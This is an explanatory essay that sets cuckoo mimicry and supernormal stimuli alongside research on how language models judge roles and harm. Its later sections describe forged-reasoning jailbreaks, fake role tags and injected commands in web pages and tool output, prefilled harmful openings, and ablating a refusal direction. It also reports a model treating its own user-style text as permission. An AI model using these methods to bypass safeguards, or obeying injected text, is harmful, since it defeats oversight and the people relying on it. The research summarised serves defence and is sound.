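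The adjustment does not always extend to secondary hosts. In *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* (2026), young cuckoos sounded like their main host but generally not like a secondary one. Either the cuckoos could not imitate the secondary host, or that host accepted them without the imitation.

### Oversized eggs

In the 1930s, Niko Tinbergen's research group began experiments on how herring gulls recognise their eggs. Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, describes how Gerard Baerends and Rudolf Drent improved the method over twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974. They offered gulls two dummy eggs at a time to test whether changing one feature changed the gulls' choice. Baerends, a former pupil of Tinbergen, made about 200 dummies, including giant and square ones, according to the University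 of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*.

According to Davies, the gulls preferred an egg to their own if it was slightly larger and more finely speckled. The University of Groningen agrees about size but says the gulls cared little about the spots. The gulls' choices were also partly learned. After sitting on an unusual dummy egg, they tended to prefer that kind later, unless it conflicted with a strong earlier preference. An experimenter could therefore mistake a preference acquired during the tests for an inborn one.

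The replication *Tinbergen revisited* points out that chicks in Tinbergen's best-known gull experiment pecked more at a model with a black patch on its bill, though people often cite the experiment as showing that chicks prefer a red patch. In another experiment, Tinbergen and a colleague found that gull chicks pecked faster at a thin red rod with three white stripes than at a parent's bill. Later tests gave some support to the idea that the rod shares features with food that chicks like. If so, the rod may be a strong cue for food rather than an exaggerated bill, and an observer can't tell which from the pecking rate alone.

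### A chick that sounds like a brood

A cuckoo chick alone in the nest gets about as much food as an average brood of reed warblers. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) tested whether its size explains this by replacing reed warbler broods with single blackbird or song thrush chicks that weighed as much as a cuckoo chick. The warblers brought these chicks much less food, roughly what they bring to one chick of their own.

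The researchers then tested the effect of sound. A single reed warbler chick called about 0.3 times a second, a whole brood 3.6 times and a cuckoo 5.6 times, while blackbird and thrush chicks called about once a second. When a loudspeaker beside a blackbird or thrush chick played the calls of a cuckoo or a warbler brood, the warblers fed the chick as much as they would a cuckoo. To check that the loudspeaker itself was not responsible, the researchers also played recordings at ordinary warbler nests. The calls of one warbler chick did not change feeding there, but those of a cuckoo or a brood increased it.

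The cuckoo probably needs the call because it has only one mouth to show. Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication*, examined how reed warbler chicks use open mouths, or gapes, together with calls, and how the cuckoo exploits this system. The parents set their feeding rate by both sight and sound, so louder calls can make up for a smaller display of gapes. Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) compared the calls of chicks from four host species with those of the cuckoos that parasitise them. The structure of the notes differed between hosts but not between their cuckoos, so these cuckoos do not tailor their notes to the host.

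This call is hard to classify as mimicry or exaggeration because warblers ordinarily hear several hungry chicks at once, but a single chick doesn't normally make that sound. A warbler that checked only the sound would accept the call, while one that compared the number of callers with the number of mouths would find a mismatch. A receiver with several cues can therefore detect an implausible combination of normal-looking cues if it compares them. Reed warblers seem to add the cues together rather than compare them.

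When researchers enlarge the hosts' brood, the hosts bring food faster than they do for a cuckoo, at least for a time. Davies suggests that a cuckoo gains nothing from demanding a rate that its hosts cannot sustain, since it depends on them for weeks. A warbler's own chick has another reason for restraint. If it called like a whole brood, it would do all the extra calling itself but have to share the extra food with its siblings.

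The cuckoo chick's begging call does not increase feeding in every species. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played begging calls over three breeding seasons at barn swallow nests in north-eastern China, where swallows rarely raise cuckoos. They expected cuckoo calls to increase feeding, but male swallows fed their chicks less often than when they heard recordings of swallow chicks. Males did this whether the calls came from cuckoos raised by the usual local host, the Oriental reed warbler, or from one raised by swallows. Females fed less only in response to calls from the warbler-raised cuckoos.

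The males also fed less during cuckoo calls than in silence, but this comparison is weaker than the one with swallow calls. The researchers always tested silence first, whereas they varied when they played the swallow calls. The cuckoo recordings were also a few decibels quieter than the swallow recordings, which may explain part of the difference. Tian and colleagues cite other experiments in which a parasite's calls did increase feeding by birds that do not normally raise it, including great tits that heard shiny cowbirds. Whether a call works as an exaggerated cue seems to depend on what the receiver responds to.

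### False mouths

In Japan, a chick of Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo also clears the nest and then has to get its hosts to feed it as if it were several chicks. It has a patch of bare skin on each wing, close in colour to the inside of its mouth, and it raises and shakes a wing when a host arrives with food. In *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging* (2005), Tanaka and Ueda propose that the patches look like extra mouths. When they painted the patches black, the chicks received less food, according to Live Science's *Murder and Deceit*.

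The hosts' mistakes support this explanation. In *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition*, Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda (2005) report that parents tried to place food on the patch instead of in the chick's mouth. If the patch only made the chick more noticeable, that would not explain this mistake.

Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011), in *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, modelled how the colours look to birds, which can see ultraviolet light. The patch was more visible than a host chick's mouth and differed in hue, mainly because it reflected more ultraviolet. This may help in a dark nest. The researchers concluded that the colour could work as a supernormal stimulus, but that nobody had yet tested how hosts respond to the exaggeration. Painting the patch black shows that hosts respond to it, but not that a brighter patch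 brings more food than an exact match would.

Experiments on the common cuckoo's bright red mouth are one reason to insist on that test, because they show that a feature can look exaggerated to a person and have no effect on its receiver. Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, reddened the mouths of the hosts' own chicks in robin, dunnock and reed warbler nests. The parents gave these chicks no more food than their nestmates, and reddening whole broods of reed warblers did not increase feeding either. These results count against biologists' long-held assumption that the colour was a supernormal stimulus.

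A parasite that shares the nest with host chicks can also get more food simply by being larger and reaching it first. Dearborn (1998) studied how brown-headed cowbird chicks obtain food in indigo bunting nests, comparing explanations based on body size, exaggerated begging and signals that host chicks do not use. He found no support for the use of different signals, and his results suggested that even a host chick could get more food by exaggerating. Davies, however, cites Lichtenstein and Sealy, who studied cowbirds in yellow warbler nests and attributed their success to competition between nestlings rather than to a supernormal stimulus. The two explanations may apply to different hosts.

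### A bird that looks larger to a neural network

Experiments on live animals cannot easily show how far a cue could evolve if it kept adapting to one receiver. Laan and de Polavieja (2018), in *Sensory cheating*, simulated this with a convolutional neural network, which recognises images by applying small filters across them. They were considering contests in which two animals judge each other's size and the smaller one retreats, so either would benefit from looking larger than it is.

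They first trained the receiver, a network, to estimate the size of a model bird in an image. They made 40,000 images by pasting the bird into small squares cut from photographs of natural scenes. The bird's height varied from 20 to 40 pixels, and its position, angle, brightness and surface noise varied too. The trained network was accurate on images it had not seen before.

Then they kept the network's weights constant and changed the birds. For each pixel of a bird, they calculated how much the network's size estimate would rise if that pixel's value rose slightly. They averaged this over 128 images with different backgrounds and positions, so that the change would not depend on one scene. They altered every pixel in the direction that raised the estimate and repeated the procedure many times. This is gradient ascent, the same kind of calculation that trains a network, but applied to the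 input instead of the weights.

The network came to rate small, medium and large birds all as considerably larger. The birds' edges became more pronounced, their centres darkened, and they developed colours absent from the training images. Laan and de Polavieja attribute the odd colours to the lack of pressure on the network to judge such inputs correctly. These birds are therefore supernormal stimuli in the sense used for gull eggs, produced by a search that pushed the input beyond the range covered in training.

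The researchers trained five networks, each with different starting weights and a different order of examples. A bird changed to fool the first network typically fooled the other four. It also fooled a network whose units used a different mathematical function, but not one trained for only 100 rounds instead of 7,000. The weakness therefore seems to come from what the networks learned about size rather than from quirks of one network. Another version of the procedure produced birds that looked larger at every viewing distance tested.

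Yet the large bird continued to look larger than the medium one, and the medium one larger than the small one. Laan and de Polavieja suggest that larger birds have more pixels to alter and can therefore cheat more. A short calculation shows how this could work. Let g_i be the rise in estimated size per unit of change in pixel i, and let each step change that pixel by η × g_i, where η is a small constant. The estimated size then rises by about

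η × (g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²), where n is the number of pixels in the bird.

If a typical pixel has similar influence in a large bird and a small one, the gain is proportional to n, the number of pixels in the bird. A bird 40 pixels tall has about four times as many pixels as one 20 pixels tall, so it gains about four times as much at each step. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, for example by letting every bird alter the same number of pixels.

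The ranking stayed correct among birds that had all cheated for the same number of steps, but a small bird that started early might still have outranked a large one that had not changed. A correct ranking also helps only a receiver that compares senders. If a bird retreated from every rival that looked taller than 35 pixels, a 30-pixel rival could win by looking 36 pixels tall, whatever the larger birds did. A warbler faces the same kind of decision, since it has to accept or reject an egg.

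The fixed network also leaves out the receiver's response. A real receiver could learn or evolve to discount bright edges and odd colours, and the senders would then have to find something else. *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* describes such "sales resistance" and adds that receivers can require a signal that is hard to produce. Laan and de Polavieja defend their simplification for cases where body patterns evolve much faster than the receiver's perception, but accept that it may fail for sexual selection, where choosers and displays evolve together. The simulated birds also had an easier search than real ones, because gradient ascent indicates the best direction for every pixel at once, whereas selection has to work with whatever variation occurs. A bright pattern also does a simulated bird no harm, though it might attract predators to a real one.

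It is also uncertain how well such patterns would work on a living eye. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, showed people pairs of nearly identical pictures, altered so that a network would classify them differently. Asked which picture of a vase was more like a cat, people chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. But they still saw a vase, while the network classified the picture as a cat with high confidence. The alterations in the bird simulation were much larger, so this result doesn't settle whether they would strongly affect real birds.

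### Loud but honest chicks and other hard cases

Suppose the weakest chick in a warbler's nest has had little food and calls much faster than its siblings. Its call may be stronger than any the parent usually hears, but the chick is the warbler's own and needs the food, so responding to the cue still serves the intended goal. A warbler that ignored unusually fast calls would resist some cuckoos but starve this chick. An upper limit does little harm in the egg example only if extreme inputs are rarely genuine, which may not be true of signals of need.

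Begging takes effort and can attract predators. Science News describes the theory that these drawbacks discourage chicks from exaggerating, so parents can rely on their calls. A well-fed chick gains little from another meal, so calling for it may not be worth the effort or risk. A host chick also has a reason not to let its siblings go hungry, because they share its genes. A parasite is unrelated to the host's chicks, which is one reason to expect it to exaggerate more.

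Lichtenstein and Dearborn (2004) point out that a parasite's intense begging might nevertheless be honest and simply reflect greater need. Experimenters can test this by changing how hungry a chick is, since begging that expresses need should change too. Kilner and Davies (1999), in *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?*, found that the cuckoo's begging did vary with its hunger. Dearborn and Lichtenstein (2002) reach a similar view of cowbirds, whose begging can carry information about need and does not always manipulate the host. A cuckoo's call can accurately signal the chick's hunger and still exploit the warbler, because feeding the chick does the warbler no good.

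Many fakes in nature combine copying with exaggeration. A cuckoo's egg may match its host's eggs in colour, but it tends to be larger and more finely speckled, like the model eggs that Davies says gulls preferred. He mentions this as a reason why perfect mimicry may not always be best for a cuckoo. The large blue caterpillars may also combine the two. *Host plant use drives genetic differentiation in syntopic populations of Maculinea alcon* reports that ants feed them in preference to their own brood, whereas a perfect copy of an ordinary ant larva should get only an equal share. The caterpillars also copy ant sounds, so their odour may not explain the whole response.

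Tanaka and Ueda (2005), in *Signal exploitation by parasitic young in birds*, divide the cases differently, by whether the parasite uses a signal that host chicks and parents use with each other. This separates the cuckoo's begging call from tricks that exploit some other sensitivity of the host. It does not measure how far a fake cue falls outside the range of genuine ones, which a check for implausible inputs depends on.

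*Arhopala zylda*, one of the caterpillars that Inui and colleagues studied, has none of the surface hydrocarbons by which ants recognise one another, yet it lives among the ants unharmed. It may escape attack because it has no cue that identifies it as an intruder. A colony that looked for poor copies or exaggerated odours would miss it, and would need to attack anything that lacked the right odour.

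## How language models judge who is speaking

Developers intend a command's authority to come from its role tag, regardless of wording. Each message starts with a special token that nobody can produce by typing, followed by the name of the role. To identify the role, a model only has to find the latest special token and the name after it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that a two-layer network could do this.

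Tag and style nearly always agree in ordinary training conversations, so a model that judged the source by style would get nearly every example right. It would misjudge text that has one role's tag and another role's style, such as a user-style command in a web page.

### Probes for a model's sense of role

Ye and colleagues measured which role a model internally assigns to each token. As a model processes text, every layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads them. For each role r, it has a list of weights w_r and a constant b_r, and it converts the activations h into a probability:

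P(role r given h) = e^(w_r · h + b_r) / (the sum of the same expression over all roles)

A probe trained on real conversations could have learned to detect either the tag or the style, since the two go together there. So the researchers made five copies of each passage of ordinary web text and tagged each copy with a different role: system, user, assistant, tool or reasoning. (Many models write out their reasoning under a separate tag before they answer.) Because the wording was identical and filler text kept position from revealing the role, the probe could succeed only by detecting how the tags changed the activations.

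They then applied the probes to a conversation between a user and the open model gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85 per cent as reasoning on average, while the user's text scored 3 per cent and the model's answers 5 per cent. When the researchers removed every tag, the reasoning still scored 83 per cent, even though the probes had learned only the effect of tags. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, as if the user had typed all of it, the reasoning scored 85 per cent as reasoning and 2 per cent as user text.

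Ye and colleagues conclude that tags and style shift the activations in the same direction, and that style shifts them further than tags do. They call this role confusion, meaning that text that imitates a role gets that role's authority. They found the same pattern in a larger test on four open models and 200 conversations. User-style text with the tool tag still scored between 76 and 88 per cent as user text, and never more than 20 per cent as tool output.

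The system role seems to depend on position instead. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the stream scored close to 100 per cent as system text, while a correctly tagged system message that began 100 tokens later scored about 5 per cent.

A probe is also trained, so it too can learn a proxy. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a standard probe separated attacks from clean text perfectly on the usual test, but also flagged 98 per cent of harmless look-alikes. Ye and colleagues' training didn't teach their probes to ignore style either, because style never varied with the tag. Their probe scores therefore need support from evidence of how models behave.

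### Forged reasoning and false commands

A model normally acts on the conclusions of its own reasoning without checking them again, so attackers can benefit from making their text look like that reasoning. Ye and colleagues took 313 harmful requests, added forged reasoning to the user messages, and tested them on six OpenAI models from 2025. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0 to 4 per cent of the time, while requests with forged reasoning succeeded about 60 per cent of the time on average. These requests succeeded in 17 to 52 per cent of cases on the three GPT-5 models and in more than 80 per cent on the other three.

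The forgeries' success depended far more on their style than on the quality of their argument. When a language model rewrote them in ordinary prose but kept the argument, their success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. Forgeries that justified the request on plainly irrelevant grounds succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for those that gave plausible grounds.

The probes showed the same change in gpt-oss-20b. They scored the forgeries as 79 per cent reasoning before the rewriting. Afterwards the score fell to 29 per cent, and the probes mostly classed the forgeries as user text. In 626 attempts across the two versions, 9 per cent succeeded in the group with the lowest reasoning scores and 90 per cent in the group with the highest.

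The model's genuine reasoning scored 68 per cent, lower than the forgeries. A later essay, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), suggests that the forgeries pack in typical features of reasoning more densely than genuine reasoning does. As measured by the probe, the forgeries are therefore supernormal stimuli as well as mimics. A check for implausibly high scores might catch them, but a more restrained forgery could pass.

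Users have no uniform style to remove, so the researchers tested false user commands differently. They hid one fixed command in web pages and varied only the text around it, using 212 templates, some of which stated outright who was speaking. They scored how strongly the command itself registered as user text. Over 1,000 trials with gpt-oss-20b, the attack success rate rose from 2 per cent in the group with the lowest scores to 70 per cent in the group with the highest.

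Templates that attributed the command to a user made up 24 per cent of all templates but all of the top 5 per cent by user score. A written claim about the source, which anybody can make, worked much like a tag. The score also predicted success among templates that claimed the same role. In the researchers' regression, a rise of ten percentage points in the score multiplied the odds of success by e^(6.01 × 0.1), or about 1.8.

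### Recognising an attack without perceiving its source

A model can resist prompt injection by detecting that a command comes from a source without authority, which works however the attacker words the command. It can also recognise the command as a known kind of attack, but this fails when the attacker finds a new kind. Both methods produce the same score on a benchmark of familiar attacks.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, separated the two by moving an instruction between roles. They told their test chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice, then added an instruction to ignore those limits. In a user's message, that instruction has no authority, so the chatbot should still refuse, but in the system message it comes from someone entitled to lift the limits. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, refused 100 per cent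 of the time when the instruction was in the user's message and 74 per cent when it was in the system message. After training meant to teach it the ranking of roles, it refused 99.8 and 99.2 per cent of the time. A test that put the instruction only in the user's message would have shown near-perfect security, although the model had become less sensitive to the source.

### Shortcuts learned in role training

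Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples to find out what a model learns when it cannot memorise attacks. Each system message set a task, such as classifying a question, and the user's text could be read either as material for that task or as a separate request. The correct response always treated it as material. They then tested the model on attacks from two online games, Gandalf and TensorTrust, in which people try to make a model reveal its instructions or grant access without a password.

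The trained model resisted many of these attacks, but some simple ones still worked when the requested task resembled those in the training system messages. The researchers therefore swapped the contents of the system and user messages, and the output hardly changed. The model had learned to treat certain kinds of task as instructions, whoever requested them. Adding swapped examples to the training data broke that association and made the model more resistant.

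| Attacks resisted by Llama-3-8B | No role training | Role training | With swapped examples added | With a position gap instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Gandalf, ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| TensorTrust, extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| TensorTrust, hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

The improved model had another shortcut. It treated whatever came closest to the start of the text as the instruction, much as gpt-oss-20b's system scores depended on position. Real system messages often open with general remarks before they state the task. In one test, inserting a few such sentences cut the share of attacks the model resisted from 100 per cent to below 50. Meaningless filler caused the same kind of failure, so the content of the remarks was not the cause.

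More varied examples reduced this problem too, but Wang and colleagues expected that fixing shortcuts one at a time would only expose others, so they tried to strengthen the genuine signal instead. A model receives a position number with every token, and they left a gap of 256 or 512 between the last number of the system message and the first number of the user's message. The gap marks every token of the user's text, not just the boundary.

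The last column of the table shows the effect of the gap without the swapped examples. The gap nearly doubled resistance to one set of attacks, barely affected another and slightly lowered a third. Swapped examples worked better than the gap alone against the task shortcut on three of the four sets, and equally well on the fourth. The gap and swapped examples together gave better protection than ordinary training when extra text came before the task. The gap lowered accuracy on ordinary password checks only slightly, from 98 per cent to 96 or 97. Fine-tuning the tokens that mark message boundaries had almost no effect.

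The models were small, and the researchers tested only two roles. Developers have since proposed other designs that separate instructions from data by marking the source of every token. Edelman and colleagues note that the published tests of several such designs did not include imitation role tags.

### Tests on models from 2026

By June 2026, most leading closed models could withstand forged reasoning, according to Ye and colleagues. The researchers think these models discount their own reasoning when it doesn't match their usual style, rather than relying on its tag. Charles Ye, who comments online as charlescye, suspects that heavy training against attacks has weakened the influence of roles in general. The evidence for this explanation is still anecdotal. Such weakening could have a serious drawback, because people can't supervise a model as well by reading its reasoning if the model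 no longer acts on it.

Role confusion also occurs without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe cases in which Anthropic's Claude wrote text that sounded like a user's command, then treated it as one in later turns. An agent that needs a person's permission for some action could give itself that permission in this way.

In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues tested newer models against text that combined a user's style with fake role tags. Software converts a fake tag into ordinary tokens, so a model that looked only for the special tokens that mark real roles would ignore it. In simple tasks with tools such as email and calendars, the attack succeeded over 95 per cent of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time.

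They also used AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks in which some of the attacker's requests are obviously harmful. A model might refuse these even from its real user, so the researchers tested the same requests from the user and from a tool. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6 per cent of them when they came from the user and 29.7 per cent when they came from a tool. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out 34.8 per cent from the user and 22 per cent from a tool. The test let the attacker insert any characters into a tool's output, and an application that filtered those characters would be harder to attack.

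Models differed in which cue misled them. Edelman and colleagues showed models conversations and asked whether a given snippet came from a tool. Some conversations had misleading style, while others had random web text surrounded by imitation tags, so style gave no clue to the source. Misleading style hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation tags did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes over style. So style is not the dominant cue in every model, and a model that has learned to rely on tags may rely on anything that looks like one.

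An experiment with a tiny two-layer model shows how training can make a model mistake imitation role tags for real ones. After training on ordinary conversations, the model judged roles by content, and imitation tags alone did not fool it. The researchers then trained it to resist misleading content. It learned to do so, but imitation tags now fooled it. The training examples included content that conflicted with the real tag but no imitation tags that did, so the model learned a rule that did not distinguish real tags from imitations.

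The same thing happened in Qwen3.5-27B, a full-sized open model that both cues had initially fooled. Training against either kind of attack worked well on new examples of that kind. But training against imitation tags did not protect the model from misleading style, and training against misleading style raised accuracy to only 36 per cent on a few kinds of imitation tag.

Open models also respond to other incidental cues when instructions conflict. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 models identically worded instructions but varied how they were delivered. When one message contained two conflicting lines, the models followed the first 72 to 95 per cent of the time. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, every model followed a policy less often when it was in a real system message than when the same text was in a user message labelled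 as the operator's policy. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranking instruction more often when the conflicting instructions were in different languages, though the average gain was only 3 points.

The tag does matter in some models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared conflicts between a system message and a user message with the same conflicts inside one user message. Three of eight models gave more weight to an instruction when it was in the system message, three gave it less, and two showed little difference. Of the three Gemma 4 models tested, the largest gave the system message the most extra weight.

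### Misperception or misplaced obedience

Role confusion arises from learned proxies rather than a failure to perceive the source. Models are given the correct cue, the tag, but rely on other cues that accompanied it in training. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a system has misgeneralized its goal only if it could do the intended task with a little extra tuning. Qwen3.5-27B came close to meeting this condition, since tuning fixed each kind of error separately. The probes could also recover the tag from neutral text, so a model does register it when no other cue conflicts with it. A warbler, by contrast, has no equivalent information about who laid an egg.

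It is less clear how the proxy leads to obedience. A model might represent a command in a web page as coming from the user, and then obey it as it should obey a user. Or it might represent the source correctly and obey anyway. To tell these apart, researchers need to know how the model represents the source when an attack succeeds, and whether changing that representation would change the model's behavior.

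Some results support misperception as an explanation. When Edelman and colleagues asked two open models who had sent each part of a tool's output, the models named the wrong source for exactly the parts that had fooled them. But their answers were easy to manipulate, and stopped revealing most attacks once the injected text included instructions on how to answer. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, measured how strongly injected text registered as system text. They report AUROC, the chance that a measure ranks a random attack above a random harmless text, where 0.5 is guessing. In a Qwen model, the role measure's AUROC was 0.82 for successful attacks and 0.63 for failed ones. A detector trained to spot injections showed the reverse, with 0.64 for successful attacks and 0.90 for failed ones. This is what we would expect if the failed attacks looked like attacks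 and the successful ones looked like trusted text. In a Gemma model, the gap on the role measure was much smaller, 0.80 against 0.76.

Other results show that recognising a risk is not enough to make a model defend against it. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Dong and colleagues on 634 steps in which an agent had encountered an injection and a probe had detected it. In 47 per cent of these steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to defend against it. Recognising a risk is not quite the same as identifying who wrote the text, but it is at least some reason not to obey.

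Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tested whether small models distinguish a command to carry out from one they should only summarise. A probe could tell the two apart with an AUROC of about 0.92, even when formatting pointed the wrong way. The researchers then altered the part of Qwen-2.5-7B's activations that carried this distinction. Changes in layers 8 to 16 never affected which tool the model chose, but changes in layers 18 to 22 did so in 82 to 98 per cent of cases. A model can therefore contain the distinction in earlier layers than those where it has much effect on the choice of tool. But the user had stated in their message what to do with the command, and no attacker was trying to blur the distinction, so models may lose it in a real attack.

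Mogford replicated the main results of Ye and colleagues on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful questions, then changed the activations directly to test whether role confusion causes the attacks to succeed. Shifting the activations along the probe's reasoning direction hardly changed the attack success rate. Shifting them along a direction built specifically to control compliance also had little effect, so the method was too weak to settle the question. Replacing the activations of forged reasoning with those of the reworded version cut success from 75 to 25 per cent, but a random change of the same size had the same effect. Two observations count against role confusion as the cause. About 95 per cent of the difference between the two versions lay outside the directions the probes used, and the reasoning score stopped predicting success once the style was held constant.

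In reply, charlescye accepted that the probes measure an effect of role perception and do not locate its cause, and that rewording changes many things at once. For the causal argument, charlescye relied on the agent trials, where the command never changed. Any other factor that explained the correlation would have to vary with real tags on neutral text, respond to false claims about the speaker and influence obedience, so it would be role perception or part of it.

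This rules out many alternatives, but a high user score might still mean that the model treats the text as something to obey, rather than as something the user wrote. A user tag indicates both, so the probes cannot separate them. A better test would train a model to name the source of every passage correctly, including passages with imitation tags and misleading style, and then check whether it still obeyed commands from web pages. If it did, developers would also have to train it to use the source when deciding which commands to follow.

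## How language models judge what is harmful and what is good

A language model has to judge what a request asks for, not only who sent it, because a user who is authorised to give instructions may still ask for help with ransomware. Developers train the model to do this with rewards, and another system, often a second model, judges which answers to reward. Neither system can observe harm or quality directly, so both can come to rely on cues, such as alarming words in a request or the length of an answer.

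### Safety training and the first words of an answer

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a request that makes these aims conflict. In one experiment, the researchers added a harmless-looking instruction about the form of the answer that made a refusal an unlikely continuation. GPT-4 then gave harmful answers, but it did not when a similar instruction left refusal likely.

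The other reason is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual format without having learned to refuse requests in that format. It may fail to recognize a harmful request of this kind because the request lacks the features that harmful requests shared in safety training. Competing objectives can make even a model that detects harm perfectly comply, if training has pushed it harder towards following the instruction than towards refusing.

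Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96 per cent of the harmful requests in the study, including all 32 adapted from the developers' safety tests. Developers have since trained against such attacks, and standard jailbreaks rarely worked on the 2025 models that Ye and colleagues tested.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changed how answers began. They compared safety-trained models with the base models they came from, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

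D = the sum, over every possible next token w, of p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w))

Here p is the safety-trained model's probability and q is the base model's. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens of a harmful answer than for later ones.

Starting a model's answers with a few words of refusal can be enough to make it look safe. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of 330 harmful instructions. When researchers made its answers start with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the phrase. A model could therefore earn most of its training reward by making such phrases likely, and the training did not penalise this shortcut. People who write example answers do not start with a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers to these requests soon all begin with a refusal, so it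 is never scored on how it continues a harmful beginning. When the researchers supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50 per cent.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, examined how an agreeable opening leads small open models to refuse fewer harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it cut refusals from 100 to 3 per cent. Kwon then strengthened the model's internal signal of harm during a short stretch of the answer. Doing this over the first half of the stretch raised refusals to 42 per cent, about as many as over the whole stretch. Doing it over the second half raised them to only 6 per cent, even at double strength.

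The supplied opening had a similar effect on a base model with no safety training. When Kwon blocked the early part of the answer from drawing on the opening, the base model's rate of harmful continuations fell from 64 to 25 per cent. The attack therefore seems to rely mainly on language models' general tendency to continue a text consistently, as Wei and colleagues had suggested.

Qi and colleagues found shallow safety training in earlier models, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes it as a known property of current ones. The paper proposes that a model write an assessment and a decision before it answers. The effect of safety training then extends over the whole assessment and peaks near the decision, so an attacker can no longer defeat it just by displacing a refusal phrase. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows how sensitive a base model can be to its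 opening. With one opening word, the model gave harmful responses to 42.4 per cent of unsafe requests, but adding a blank line before that word reduced the rate to 0.2 per cent.

### An internal direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in the activations of 13 open chat models. For each model, they computed

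r = average activations on harmful instructions − average activations on harmless instructions

This difference is a direction in the space of activations. To remove it, they replaced the activations x with

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1.

The models then complied with most harmful requests. Adding r instead made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Anyone with a model's weights can make the removal permanent, so refusal training gives little protection once people can download the model.

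Later work found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, in nearly the same proportions. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model phrased its refusal. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the incomplete or unsupported requests.

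Arditi and colleagues' comparison also could not show whether r represents harm or refusal, because the models refused the harmful instructions and accepted the harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two by studying harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, just before the answer, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the directions for harm and refusal had a similarity of only about 0.1. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar figure, 0.16, for the newer GPT-OSS.

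To test whether the harm and refusal directions do different things, Zhao, Huang and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". In the online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that "No" is an answer to this question, not a refusal. The researchers' slides also show that adding the refusal direction to a request about making a bomb changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", as if the request were harmless. The refusal direction therefore seems to promote negative words, whatever they mean in context. One of the researchers replied, accepting that it may work in this shallow way.

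Language models appear to learn to represent harm before post-training. In the exploratory post *harmfulness directions in olmo*, harmfulness directions from late in pretraining already had a modest effect on the finished model's behaviour, while directions from any stage of post-training had a much stronger effect. Post-training may therefore mostly connect an existing representation of harm to behaviour.

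### Representing harm and complying anyway

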